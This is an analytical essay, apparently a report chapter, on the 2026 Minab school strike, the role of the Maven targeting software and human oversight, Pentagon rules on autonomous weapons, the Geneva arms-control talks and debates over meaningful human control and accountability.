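*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a September Bloomberg investigation that gives the figure of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped his staff "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds".

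A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but the time available to review each one depends on how many teams share the work. A single team checking every target in turn would have 86 seconds for each, while fifty teams working around the clock would have 72 minutes. Staff can also review targets long before a war. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials had been developing Iranian targets for several years, though they reportedly added hundreds of new locations to the lists of potential targets in the final weeks.

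The pace suggests that officers approving strikes on the first day relied heavily on earlier work. They could safely approve a strike quickly if that work was sound, but a quick approval would repeat any mistake caused by out-of-date information.

Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut the time staff needed to build and vet lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. They did not say how long anyone spent reviewing the school.

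### What happened at Minab

The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, authenticated video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and ProPublica notes that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran, then said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. His administration has not formally accepted responsibility.

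The number of missiles is less certain. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives two, while Just Security reported in March that three had struck in quick succession.

Reported death tolls also vary. The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Iranian state media gave higher figures, including 168 dead in some reports and 168 children and 14 adults in another. Many reports call the school a girls' school, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils.

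The school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps' navy, and the missile that hit it seems to have struck where it was aimed. Wes Bryant, the former controller who wrote about strike cells, examined a satellite image for a PBS programme carried by WHYY. It showed six precise hits inside the base and a seventh on the school. Bryant called the attack "a deliberately targeted strike package". A UN fact-finding mission also concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building (Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*).

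The Minab school strike was planned rather than dynamic. According to preliminary findings reported by TIME (2026), officers at Central Command had put the school on their target list using outdated intelligence. The military calls this deliberate targeting, a term that does not imply anyone intended to kill children. The strike was also not close air support, since no published account mentions friendly troops nearby or a controller directing the attack.

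The UN mission found that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Although the building was already on the target list, a late report of this kind could have affected how high it ranked or when the missiles were launched.

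A planned strike should allow more time for checking than a dynamic one. In many dynamic strikes, however, a pilot can also check the target and might notice a playground. The cruise missiles used at Minab had no pilot and flew to coordinates from a database.

### A record more than nine years out of date

The school building had once been part of the naval base. Satellite images studied by Human Rights Watch (2026) show that a wall went up between February and September 2016, separating the school from the rest of the compound. The school also gained its own street entrance, without a guard post, and two watchtowers less than 50 metres away disappeared. By August 2017 the courtyard had a marked football pitch. Anyone with access to recent commercial images could have seen these changes.

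Accounts of what happened inside the US military come mainly from officials who spoke to reporters, often anonymously. They said that the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main intelligence agency, still classified the building as a military target and passed it to Central Command, which included it in a package of targets for the missile strike. The New York Times suggested that one reason the agency had not updated the classification was that it had long concentrated on other things, such as Iran's missiles, while Trump made Iran's navy a top priority in this war.

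News organisations have reported three missed chances to correct the record:

- In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded it, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The people choosing targets never saw the note.
- Senior commanders bypassed warnings in a database that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. This comes from Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026). Press TV is Iranian state media, but it was relaying a report by the American broadcaster CNN.
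- Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not do so for the school. Erfan attributes this to Bloomberg's sources.

The second and third reports could both be true if the warnings appeared in one system while staff were relying on another, or if the warnings were too general to single out the school. It is hard to tell without the Pentagon's report.

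The cuts to civilian protection removed another possible check. Bloomberg found that no official responsible for preventing civilian harm reviewed the site before the strike. Central Command's one remaining specialist could not have examined more than 1,000 targets. A larger team might also have missed the school, but its ordinary work would have included comparing the old record with a recent image.

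As at Kunduz, someone found evidence that should have prevented the attack, but it did not reach the person who approved the strike. The failure at Kunduz, where the gunship's camera operator found the evidence, happened within an hour. The analyst's finding about Minab dated from 2019, which left nearly seven years to pass it on.

### Was AI to blame?

In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was human and unlikely to have come from new technology. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. But in September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts.

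These accounts can be reconciled. People had classified the building as military years earlier, so the school could have become a target without AI misidentifying it. The later accounts concern why nobody corrected the mistake, and dependence on software may have been a major reason.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. These additions don't prove that the software was at fault, but they suggest that such checks were feasible earlier, which makes the decision to do without them more important. That decision may have been the Pentagon's as much as Palantir's.

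Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

Some critics claim much more than the evidence supports. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, write that it "appears increasingly certain" that Claude, working within Maven, identified the school as a target. They cite a Substack post and a Guardian article whose headline suggests that AI was wrongly blamed. Their claim also conflicts with what officials told The New York Times and Semafor. Their broader argument, which does not depend on this claim, is that people formally approve every target, but that haste, opaque software and weak incentives to object make the approval less meaningful.

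Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House similarly warns that automation bias could make approval "a mere formality". In the experiments described earlier, people had to resist bad advice. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the staff at Central Command instead took the absence of a warning as reassurance. That may be harder to resist, because there is no recommendation to question, and staff would need to know which checks the software performs to understand what the lack of a warning meant.

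At a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses raised concerns about speed and said that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike only partly supports the concern about speed. The military had years of peacetime to correct the record and did not, so slower targeting on the day would have helped only if somebody had used the extra time to look at a new image.

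Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts that armed forces cannot keep their present form of human oversight while targeting at machine speed. He wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements should stay with people, and to use AI to improve oversight as well as to find targets. He points out that in British practice a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser considers whether they should. Software is much better suited to checking the age of a satellite image than to deciding whether a strike is worth the political damage.

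### The unpublished investigation

Within two weeks of the strike, a preliminary American inquiry had found that US forces were probably responsible. The Pentagon then gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. Members of Congress said the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command had held it since, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent.

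KEYT reported that an official told CNN Central Command needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. On 19 May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end". In July lawmakers demanded the release of its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

CNN also reported in July that nobody had ordered the Defense Intelligence Agency to carry out its usual intelligence review of the strike. The agency had reviewed earlier attacks on Iranian nuclear sites without an express request, and its findings undermined Trump's description of how effective the attacks had been. The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job, which may have discouraged the agency from starting another review unasked. A review by the agency would also have had a weakness,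 because the outdated record was its own.

On 15 October Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to publish the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). In early December, more than nine months after the strike, there was still no sign of publication, whereas the military released its Kunduz report less than seven months after that attack. At Kunduz, too, the investigation went to a commander whose headquarters was under examination.

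The UN mission is the only official body to have published a full account. On 17 September it found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the attack was a war crime because US forces had been reckless about whether they were hitting a civilian building. It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. The US State Department said it did not consider the report credible. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. The mission did not have the Pentagon's internal records, which would show what the people who approved the strike knew.

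### A supplier that wanted a say

While its model was part of Maven, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use it. Klare reports that the company refused to let its technology be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Pentagon officials, citing military necessity, pressed it to remove its restrictions, which they called "woke AI", according to Küsters and Conradie. By May 2026 the government had barred Anthropic from supplying the military, and the Pentagon had recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to replace it.

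The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that elected governments and their commanders, rather than a private company, should decide how to fight a war. A supplier that could withdraw a tool during a campaign would have a kind of veto that no officer had granted it. But a company knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do, and can decline to sell the model for work it considers unsafe. Küsters and Conradie regard such restrictions as a form of governance and argue that the Pentagon was wrong to treat them as ideological interference.

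Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have prevented the Minab strike. The target was abroad, and officers approved it, so Maven was serving as a decision support system. The limits governed broad kinds of use and gave the company no say over individual targets. If Amodei did not know months later whether Claude had been involved, the company could not have objected at the time.

Palantir probably had more practical influence, although it did not seek a comparable say over policy. Its engineers help determine what Maven checks and what appears on the screen, which can affect a particular strike in ways a contract rarely does.

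### Which decisions can be traced to a person

For some decisions the public knows the name of the person responsible. For others, the military probably knows the name but has not published it. A few may have no name attached at all:

| Decision or omission | Who was responsible, as far as is known |
|---|---|
| **Cutting the civilian-protection staff** | Hegseth |
| **Classifying the building as military** | The Defense Intelligence Agency, probably correctly at the time |
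| **Leaving the classification unchanged after 2016** | The same agency, but no identified person |
| **Keeping the 2019 note separate from the main database** | No identified person |
| **Putting the school in the strike package** | Unnamed officers at Central Command |
| **Bypassing the reported warnings** | Unnamed senior commanders |
| **Ranking the school as a target** | Unknown, including whether software did it |
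| **Building Maven without a check that would have caught the error** | Palantir and the Pentagon, in unknown proportions |
| **Approving the strike** | An unnamed officer with engagement authority |
| **Launching the missiles** | An unnamed crew |

In March, Iranian embassies published photographs of two officers from an American destroyer and accused them of authorising the launch, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Iran names two US officers over Minab school strike, shares images* (2026). The United States has not confirmed this. Even if Iran is right about the ship, its officers may have had only coordinates and an order, and little means of finding out that the building was a school.

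The Pentagon's report, if published, could identify who assembled the strike package, who bypassed the warnings and who approved the attack. Maven's records might also show who clicked on what, but not how carefully they had looked. Responsibility for the outdated classification is harder to assign. It stayed in the database for more than nine years, apparently because no one was specifically assigned to check whether it was still true.

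## Autonomous aircraft and weapons: who decides when the machine selects the target

The missiles that hit the Minab school flew to a building that people had put on a target list. With an autonomous weapon, people decide what kind of target to attack, where and for how long, and the machine finds the specific target. Whoever activates the weapon may not know what it will hit, or whether it will find anything to attack.

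### Uncrewed jets that fly with fighters

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force wants to send into battle alongside its fighters. *USAFE boss shares ‘vignettes’ for CCA drone employment in Europe* (Harper, 2026) reports that Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, said in September 2026 that the Air Force was aiming to field 500 of them by 2032. *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the defence company's jet had by then flown with F-35 fighters, but that Anduril was still working towards a true demonstration of crewed and uncrewed aircraft operating as a team. Flying near an F-35 is a much easier test than finding and attacking a target on its pilot's orders.

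Lieutenant General Jason Hinds, who commands US Air Forces in Europe, told reporters that month that CCAs could shoot down cruise missiles and one-way attack drones there, a job for which NATO countries had been sending crewed fighters. If an enemy invaded NATO territory, he said, they could destroy its air defences and "potentially even attack fielded forces". He expected experiments to begin soon, perhaps in the United States first.

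He did not mention close air support. An attack on fielded forces would become close air support if friendly troops were near enough, and someone would then have to take the controller's brief, read it back and describe the target. An F-35 pilot could do this and pass the target to a CCA flying nearby. The controller would then be clearing the CCA's weapon by speaking to the F-35 pilot, and would need to know which aircraft had its camera on the right building.

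Hinds also did not say who would authorise a CCA to fire. He said "you don't always have to have a human in a cockpit" to defend against a drone, but a person on the ground or in another aircraft could still choose every target.

### Flying alone and choosing a target

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it chooses its own targets once activated, and semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected.

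An aircraft's skill at flying itself does not affect the classification. An armed CCA could fall into any of these categories, depending on how its crew on the ground or in the air used it:

| What the CCA does without help | How the directive would classify it |
|---|---|
| **Takes off, keeps formation and lands** | Flight alone does not make it an autonomous weapon |
| **Finds a missile launcher and shows it to a pilot, who selects it** | Semi-autonomous |
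| **Chooses the moment to fire at a launcher the pilot has selected** | Semi-autonomous |
| **Searches a valley and attacks any launcher of a certain model** | Autonomous |
| **Does the same while an operator watches and can stop it** | Autonomous and "operator-supervised" |

People often confuse these terms, especially "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", because both involve a person. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon picks the target before the attack, while the operator of a supervised autonomous weapon lets the machine pick and has to notice a bad choice in time to stop it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions and worries that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

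An operator can select a group instead of a single target, but it must be a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and a model of tank does not count. An officer who sets a weapon to attack the four tanks now crossing a bridge has selected the targets. If the officer instead sets it to attack any tank of that model near the bridge, the machine selects the targets, even if the same four tanks are the only ones there.

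Some missiles start looking for a target only after launch. The Department of Defense counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximise the chance that the missile's seeker will find only the chosen target. The same missile can therefore be semi-autonomous in one attack and autonomous in another. If a pilot fires one at a lone ship in open water, there is little else for it to find. In a crowded harbour, the pilot's choice of ship may have much less influence on which ship it hits.

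The arrangement in the third row of the table leaves more to the aircraft than it seems to. If a pilot selects a launcher and the aircraft chooses when to fire, the pilot has decided on the target but not on the circumstances of the attack, which can change within minutes. For example, children might be standing beside the launcher five minutes after the pilot selects it.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

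The directive's central rule is that both kinds of weapon must be designed to let the people who command and operate them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The glossary defines a flotilla of enemy vessels as a specific target group, but it does not define an appropriate level of judgement.

The weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator before continuing. Its controls must show trained operators which actions they have to take and which the system will take. The armed services must test it realistically against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

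Anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons must do so "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The services must certify that operators understand what the weapon can and cannot do. Commanders of military campaigns may use a weapon only in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval, so a general could not use one approved for attacking ships against lorries.

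None of this requires a person to look at each target. Suppose two officers each use a munition that circles over an area and dives on missile launchers. One studies an hour of video, marks out two square kilometres with no houses, and activates the munition for ten minutes. The other draws a box round half a province and activates it for as long as its fuel lasts. The weapon's design allows both officers to exercise judgement. Only the duty to take appropriate care, and the law of war behind it, restrict the second officer.

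NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who says that, under the 2023 directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not use that phrase, and the official's statement is true only if switching on an autonomous weapon counts as being "in the loop".

War on the Rocks argues for abandoning talk of a loop because it falsely implies continuous human oversight, which many conventional weapons also lack. It says people exercise their judgement when they authorise force, before a weapon is deployed. This is a fair description of a cruise missile, which nobody steers as it approaches its target. But the officer who approves a cruise missile strike has a particular building in mind and can ask for a recent photograph of it. An officer who activates an autonomous weapon cannot do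 this, because the target is still only a description.

War on the Rocks also points out that the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) saw the directive as evidence that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but as an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The two mostly agree on what the directive does but disagree about whether a process is enough without a ban.

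### Which weapons need approval from the top

An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice, before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition the second.

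At the first review, these officials check how the design limits the risk to anything that is not a target, whether testing is planned, and whether lawyers have done a preliminary review. At the second, they look for evidence from tests and training, a completed legal review, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Somebody must also monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could make it fail. A substantial change to the algorithms or intended targets can require repeating both reviews.

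The reviewers approve a type of weapon, perhaps years before anyone uses it. They could require that a munition ignore vehicles near houses, for example, but someone else will decide whether to release it over a particular valley.

The Department of Defense exempts four groups from senior review:

| Exempt group | Example |
|---|---|
| **Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode** | A CCA that can fire only at targets a pilot has selected |
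| **Supervised weapons that protect staffed bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft from sudden or massed attack** | A gun that shoots down drones diving on an air base |
| **Supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles** | A CCA that shoots down a missile aimed at another CCA |
| **Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force** | A transmitter that disables a drone's electronics |

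The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only attacks on equipment, so a weapon that selects people as targets always needs the review. Exempt weapons must still meet the other rules on testing, legal review and human judgement.

Some of Hinds's proposed missions would need both approvals, and others probably would not. A CCA that defended the F-35 beside it from an incoming missile, with an operator supervising, would probably be exempt. A CCA that shot down drones heading for an air base might be too. It is less clear that the exemption for bases would cover a patrol over open countryside, where the drones could be heading anywhere. A CCA that selected air defence radars or enemy troops for itself would need both.

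The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the waiver does not exempt the weapon from the law of war. Still, officers are most likely to find the review inconvenient during a war, when they want a new weapon quickly and have the least time to discover its faults.

Software that only recommends targets is outside the directive because it is not a weapon system. The directive therefore did not require this review for Maven, which helped choose targets in Iran, even though Maven's mistakes could send a missile to the wrong place. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole AI-assisted chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. This would close the gap, but it could also force officials to decide whether a change to a map layer or a database counts as a new version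 of a weapon, so they would need a sensible threshold.

### The order to rewrite the directive

These rules come from the January 2023 edition, and parts of them may have changed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September. One aim of the update was to keep the chain of command intact when the Pentagon adopts AI.

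The memorandum requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be controllable, and defines this as being able to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it as needed. If the Pentagon applied that strictly to weapons, it would struggle to justify a munition that nobody can contact after launch. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on. After the dispute with Anthropic, the government evidently did not want suppliers to be able to stop an attack.

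Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, concerned that a hasty update would endanger American and allied troops (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would address the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes these as questions about unintended harm to the military's own side. The Pentagon may be more receptive to them than to arguments about civilians. A Senate panel has since approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

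As the deadline approached, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI mandate* argued that better definitions would not be enough and that human control should be hardcoded. One way to do this would be to build a weapon that cannot fire without a code from an authorised person. That would settle who decides, but the weapon would be useless whenever the enemy jammed the radio, which is one of the main situations armed forces want autonomous weapons for.

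The Pentagon is also reorganising to get more uncrewed weapons into service. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces cheaply and in large numbers. The mission statement does not specify who will approve the attacks those forces carry out.

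### What governments decided in Geneva

International rules are further behind. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its members met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference, and most wanted to start negotiating a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

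The convention's members take decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen countries wanted to finish in a year.
2. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the plan was in square brackets, which diplomats use for wording they have not agreed.
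3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law.
4. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, a further draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised that the instrument would be binding.
5. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

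The conference agreed on this last version. The expert group on autonomous weapons will keep working on a text until 2028 and will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The members did not ban or restrict any weapon. The existing law of war still applies, including the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters.

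Both Løvold and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blame the United States and Russia. The evidence against Russia is more specific. Its delegation blocked the agenda on the Monday and reportedly rejected the word "negotiate" on the last night, saying it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations. Løvold, who wants a treaty, says the United States helped weaken the text but lists fewer specific American objections. Countries that want binding rules could now negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the consent of either country. That treaty would not bind countries that stayed out of it, probably including some with the most advanced weapons.

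### One valley, attacked in two ways

Defenders of autonomous weapons can point out that armed forces already authorize attacks without approving each one. Under Type 3 control, a controller sets limits and the pilot may then attack several times without asking again. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon for a set area and time seems to do much the same.

Suppose an enemy rocket battery has hidden six launch trucks in a dry valley, three kilometres from a friendly battalion. A scout on a ridge can see all six. The battalion commander limits the attack to the launchers, between 14:00 and 14:30, inside a marked box and more than 300 metres from the farm at its southern end.

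In the first version, a controller gives these limits to the pilots of two F/A-18s. The pilots read the limits back, describe the six trucks and hear "cleared to engage". In the second version, the battalion releases six munitions that circle over the valley. The munitions have the same box, half-hour and protected area round the farm, and software that recognises this model of launcher.

| Time | What happens | The two pilots | The munitions |
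|---|---|---|---|
| **14:04** | Two launchers stand in the open | Destroy both | Destroy both |
| **14:09** | A lorry with a drilling rig drives into the box | Can see that it was not one of the six | Attack it if the software mistakes it for a launcher |
| **14:15** | Two families on tractors stop beside the third launcher | Hold their bombs if they notice, and tell the controller | Attack, unless the designers made the software look for people and wait |
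| **14:21** | A friendly patrol reaches the fourth launcher early | Stop when the controller calls an abort | Stop only if they have a radio link and somebody uses it |
| **14:30** | Time runs out | Stop, if they are watching the clock | Stop automatically |

The comparison works well at 14:04 because, in both versions, one permission covers several attacks and the commander relies on the valley staying roughly as it was when he or she set the limits. At 14:30 the machine may be more reliable than the pilots, who might be tempted to make a late attack when they are short of fuel and have one launcher left.

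From 14:09 it matters that the controller cleared the pilots to attack six particular trucks, which the scout could see and the pilots had described, while the commander permitted the munitions to attack anything that looked like a certain model. In the directive's terms, the six trucks are a specific target group and the model is a general class. Type 3 control therefore most resembles a semi-autonomous weapon and is a poor precedent for one that selects its own targets. Although they also had pilots, the flights that went out over the Iraqi army in 1991 to find their own targets are a better precedent.

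The pilots can also doubt the brief. If the scout had been wrong and all six trucks carried drilling equipment, a pilot might see workers fitting a length of pipe and ask the controller what the scout had actually seen. The munitions might not strike the trucks either, because the shapes did not match. But if the software found a match, it would not check whether the commander had been misinformed.

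At 14:15, the pilots can react to something that nobody anticipated. Designers can train software to look for people, tractors or a red cross on a roof, and better AI will recognise more of them. The software could also send a picture to an operator and wait for an answer, as the directive allows. A good radio link and an attentive operator could remove most of the difference between the pilots and the software here. The difference would be greatest if the radio were jammed. War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

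Pilots can refuse to strike, even for a reason their commander would have rejected, while an autonomous munition can hold back only for reasons built into it beforehand. Some commanders would consider the munition's limit an advantage, since pilots can be wrong to refuse, and an enemy launcher they spare may kill soldiers an hour later.

Pilots are a limited safeguard. In a "bomb on coordinate" attack they may never see the target, and from jets flying high and fast they could easily fail to notice two families under a tree. The gunship crew at Kunduz had doubts and the right to refuse, but still fired on the hospital. A weapon that flew to the original coordinates would have missed the hospital, though it would have hit the intelligence compound without adequate grounds. Weapons that follow instructions exactly can still kill civilians when the instructions are wrong, as at Minab, where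 missiles flew exactly where they were sent and hit a school.

If each of the two pilots had an independent 50% chance of noticing the families, there would be a 75% chance that at least one noticed and could warn the other. But six munitions with identical software and similar views would tend to make the same mistake. A commander could also release sixty munitions with hardly more effort than six, whereas sixty jets would carry at least sixty people who might object.

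A careful commander would therefore set tighter limits for the munitions than for the pilots. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the valley at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that at least one will arrive is about 22% in half an hour and about 4% in five minutes. Half an hour might be reasonable for two pilots who are watching the road, but even five minutes might be too long for munitions that would not recognise a family on a tractor.

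## Who answers for a strike when control is shared

Suppose the munitions in the valley kill one of the families on the tractors. The commander set limits that looked safe. The designers never promised that the software would recognise a tractor, and the officials who approved the weapon had never heard of this valley. Nobody chose to attack a family, but somebody may still have to explain the decision, take the blame, go to prison or pay the survivors. The same person doesn't have to do all of these. For example, a government can owe compensation for a strike even if no officer deserves punishment.

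Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, argues that working out who answers for a strike means looking earlier than the moment when a person or machine releases the weapon, which is where many people look.

### Control before the aircraft takes off

The main finding of *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) is that people exercise control through all six phases of NATO's targeting process, from setting objectives to assessing the damage, although forces use their weapons only in the fifth. The Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned the research, which drew on formal interviews and informal conversations with more than fifty military practitioners, including intelligence officers, planners, commanders and legal advisers. Ekelhof also took part in targeting courses and war games.

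Much of the choosing happens in the second phase, target development, when staff study, check and rank possible targets, which can take months. A Pentagon intelligence specialist told Ekelhof that intelligence staff do 85 to 90% of the work of targeting. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that the pilot does little of that work.

Ekelhof gives an example in *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. An F-16 pilot flies through cloud and heavy rain at night to drop satellite-guided bombs on a military compound. Staff have already approved the target, estimated the harm to civilians and supplied the coordinates. The pilot flies within range and presses the release switch when the aircraft's computer suggests it, without seeing the compound, gathering any intelligence about it or doing any legal analysis.

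If only the pilot's control counted, this routine strike might fail the test of meaningful human control. Ekelhof would ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions, and calls this arrangement "distributed control". (This is much the same as shared control, and not what the US Air Force means by the term.)

This argument matters for AI because software can influence a strike without being part of a weapon. A program that selects which images an analyst sees affects which targets reach the commander's list. Ekelhof made this point in 2018, when Project Maven was still training software to label drone video. The Minab strike supports the point, since the fatal mistake was in a database before anyone launched a missile.

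Some supporters of meaningful human control reply that they never meant only control at the moment a weapon is released. An early proponent, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, describes human control as all the structures that people create to manage the conduct of war. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* discusses a hypothetical autonomous weapon that kills six noncombatants, and considers the control exercised by its designers and the planner who authorised its use, as well as its operator. Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that planning matters, but they disagree about how much careful planning can make up for a lack of control later.

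### What planning cannot cover

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, criticise what they call the Dutch or "wider loop" approach, under which commanders exercise meaningful control at the planning stage. They cite Ekelhof's article as an example. They accept that the approach has some use when staff already know that a target exists and where it is. But they call it "largely unhelpful" for dynamic targeting, because planners cannot vet a target that nobody has seen yet. They worry especially about munitions that circle for long periods, since the conditions that made a launch acceptable can change before the munition finds a target.

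Ekelhof's account partly supports the objection. Pilots on dynamic missions may take off knowing little more than the area they are to patrol. Controllers then give them only the information they need to attack effectively, so the pilots may not know what type of target they are hitting. But Ekelhof does not claim that planning alone is enough, and notes that a pilot's part in complying with the law may be very different in dynamic targeting. The objection therefore weakens the Dutch policy more than the research. The Dutch government's own advisers have since taken a firmer position. AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2021) recommends that the Netherlands call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and for regulation of semi-autonomous ones.

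Ekelhof's 2018 article leaves out self-defence, which is a more serious limitation for close air support. Ekelhof excludes it because forces defending themselves use no elaborate targeting process, have less time to plan and face fewer policy constraints. This makes sense for the article's examples, which are mostly automatic defences against incoming missiles. But ground troops often call for aircraft because someone is shooting at them, and at Kunduz and in Syria a claim of self-defence removed much of the usual checking. The article's theory finds control in months of target development, so it offers little help when a patrol has been under fire for only a few minutes. Ekelhof's doctoral thesis, *The Distributed Conduct of War* (2019), develops the wider argument about control and legal compliance.

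Software may bring some of the planning back into self-defence. *Reshaping Close Support*, from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, describes an invented battle in which a unit about to be overrun sends an urgent digital message. The software gives the message priority and proposes that two rocket launchers lay a minefield in the enemy's path and that three artillery platoons fire on the vehicles when they reach it. People had to decide beforehand how the software would rank such calls and match weapons to them. Ekelhof's approach is useful here because it directs attention to those people as well as to the officer who accepts the proposal in a hurry.

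Amoroso and Tamburrini would set the required level of human control according to the weapon, the task and the place. They adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | Who does what | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| **2** | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | By default |
| **3** | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | For planned targets, or in places such as deserts where a person confirms that there are no civilians |
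| **4** | Software selects and attacks, and a person can override it | For defending occupied sites and vehicles, for example against rockets |
| **5** | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Never |

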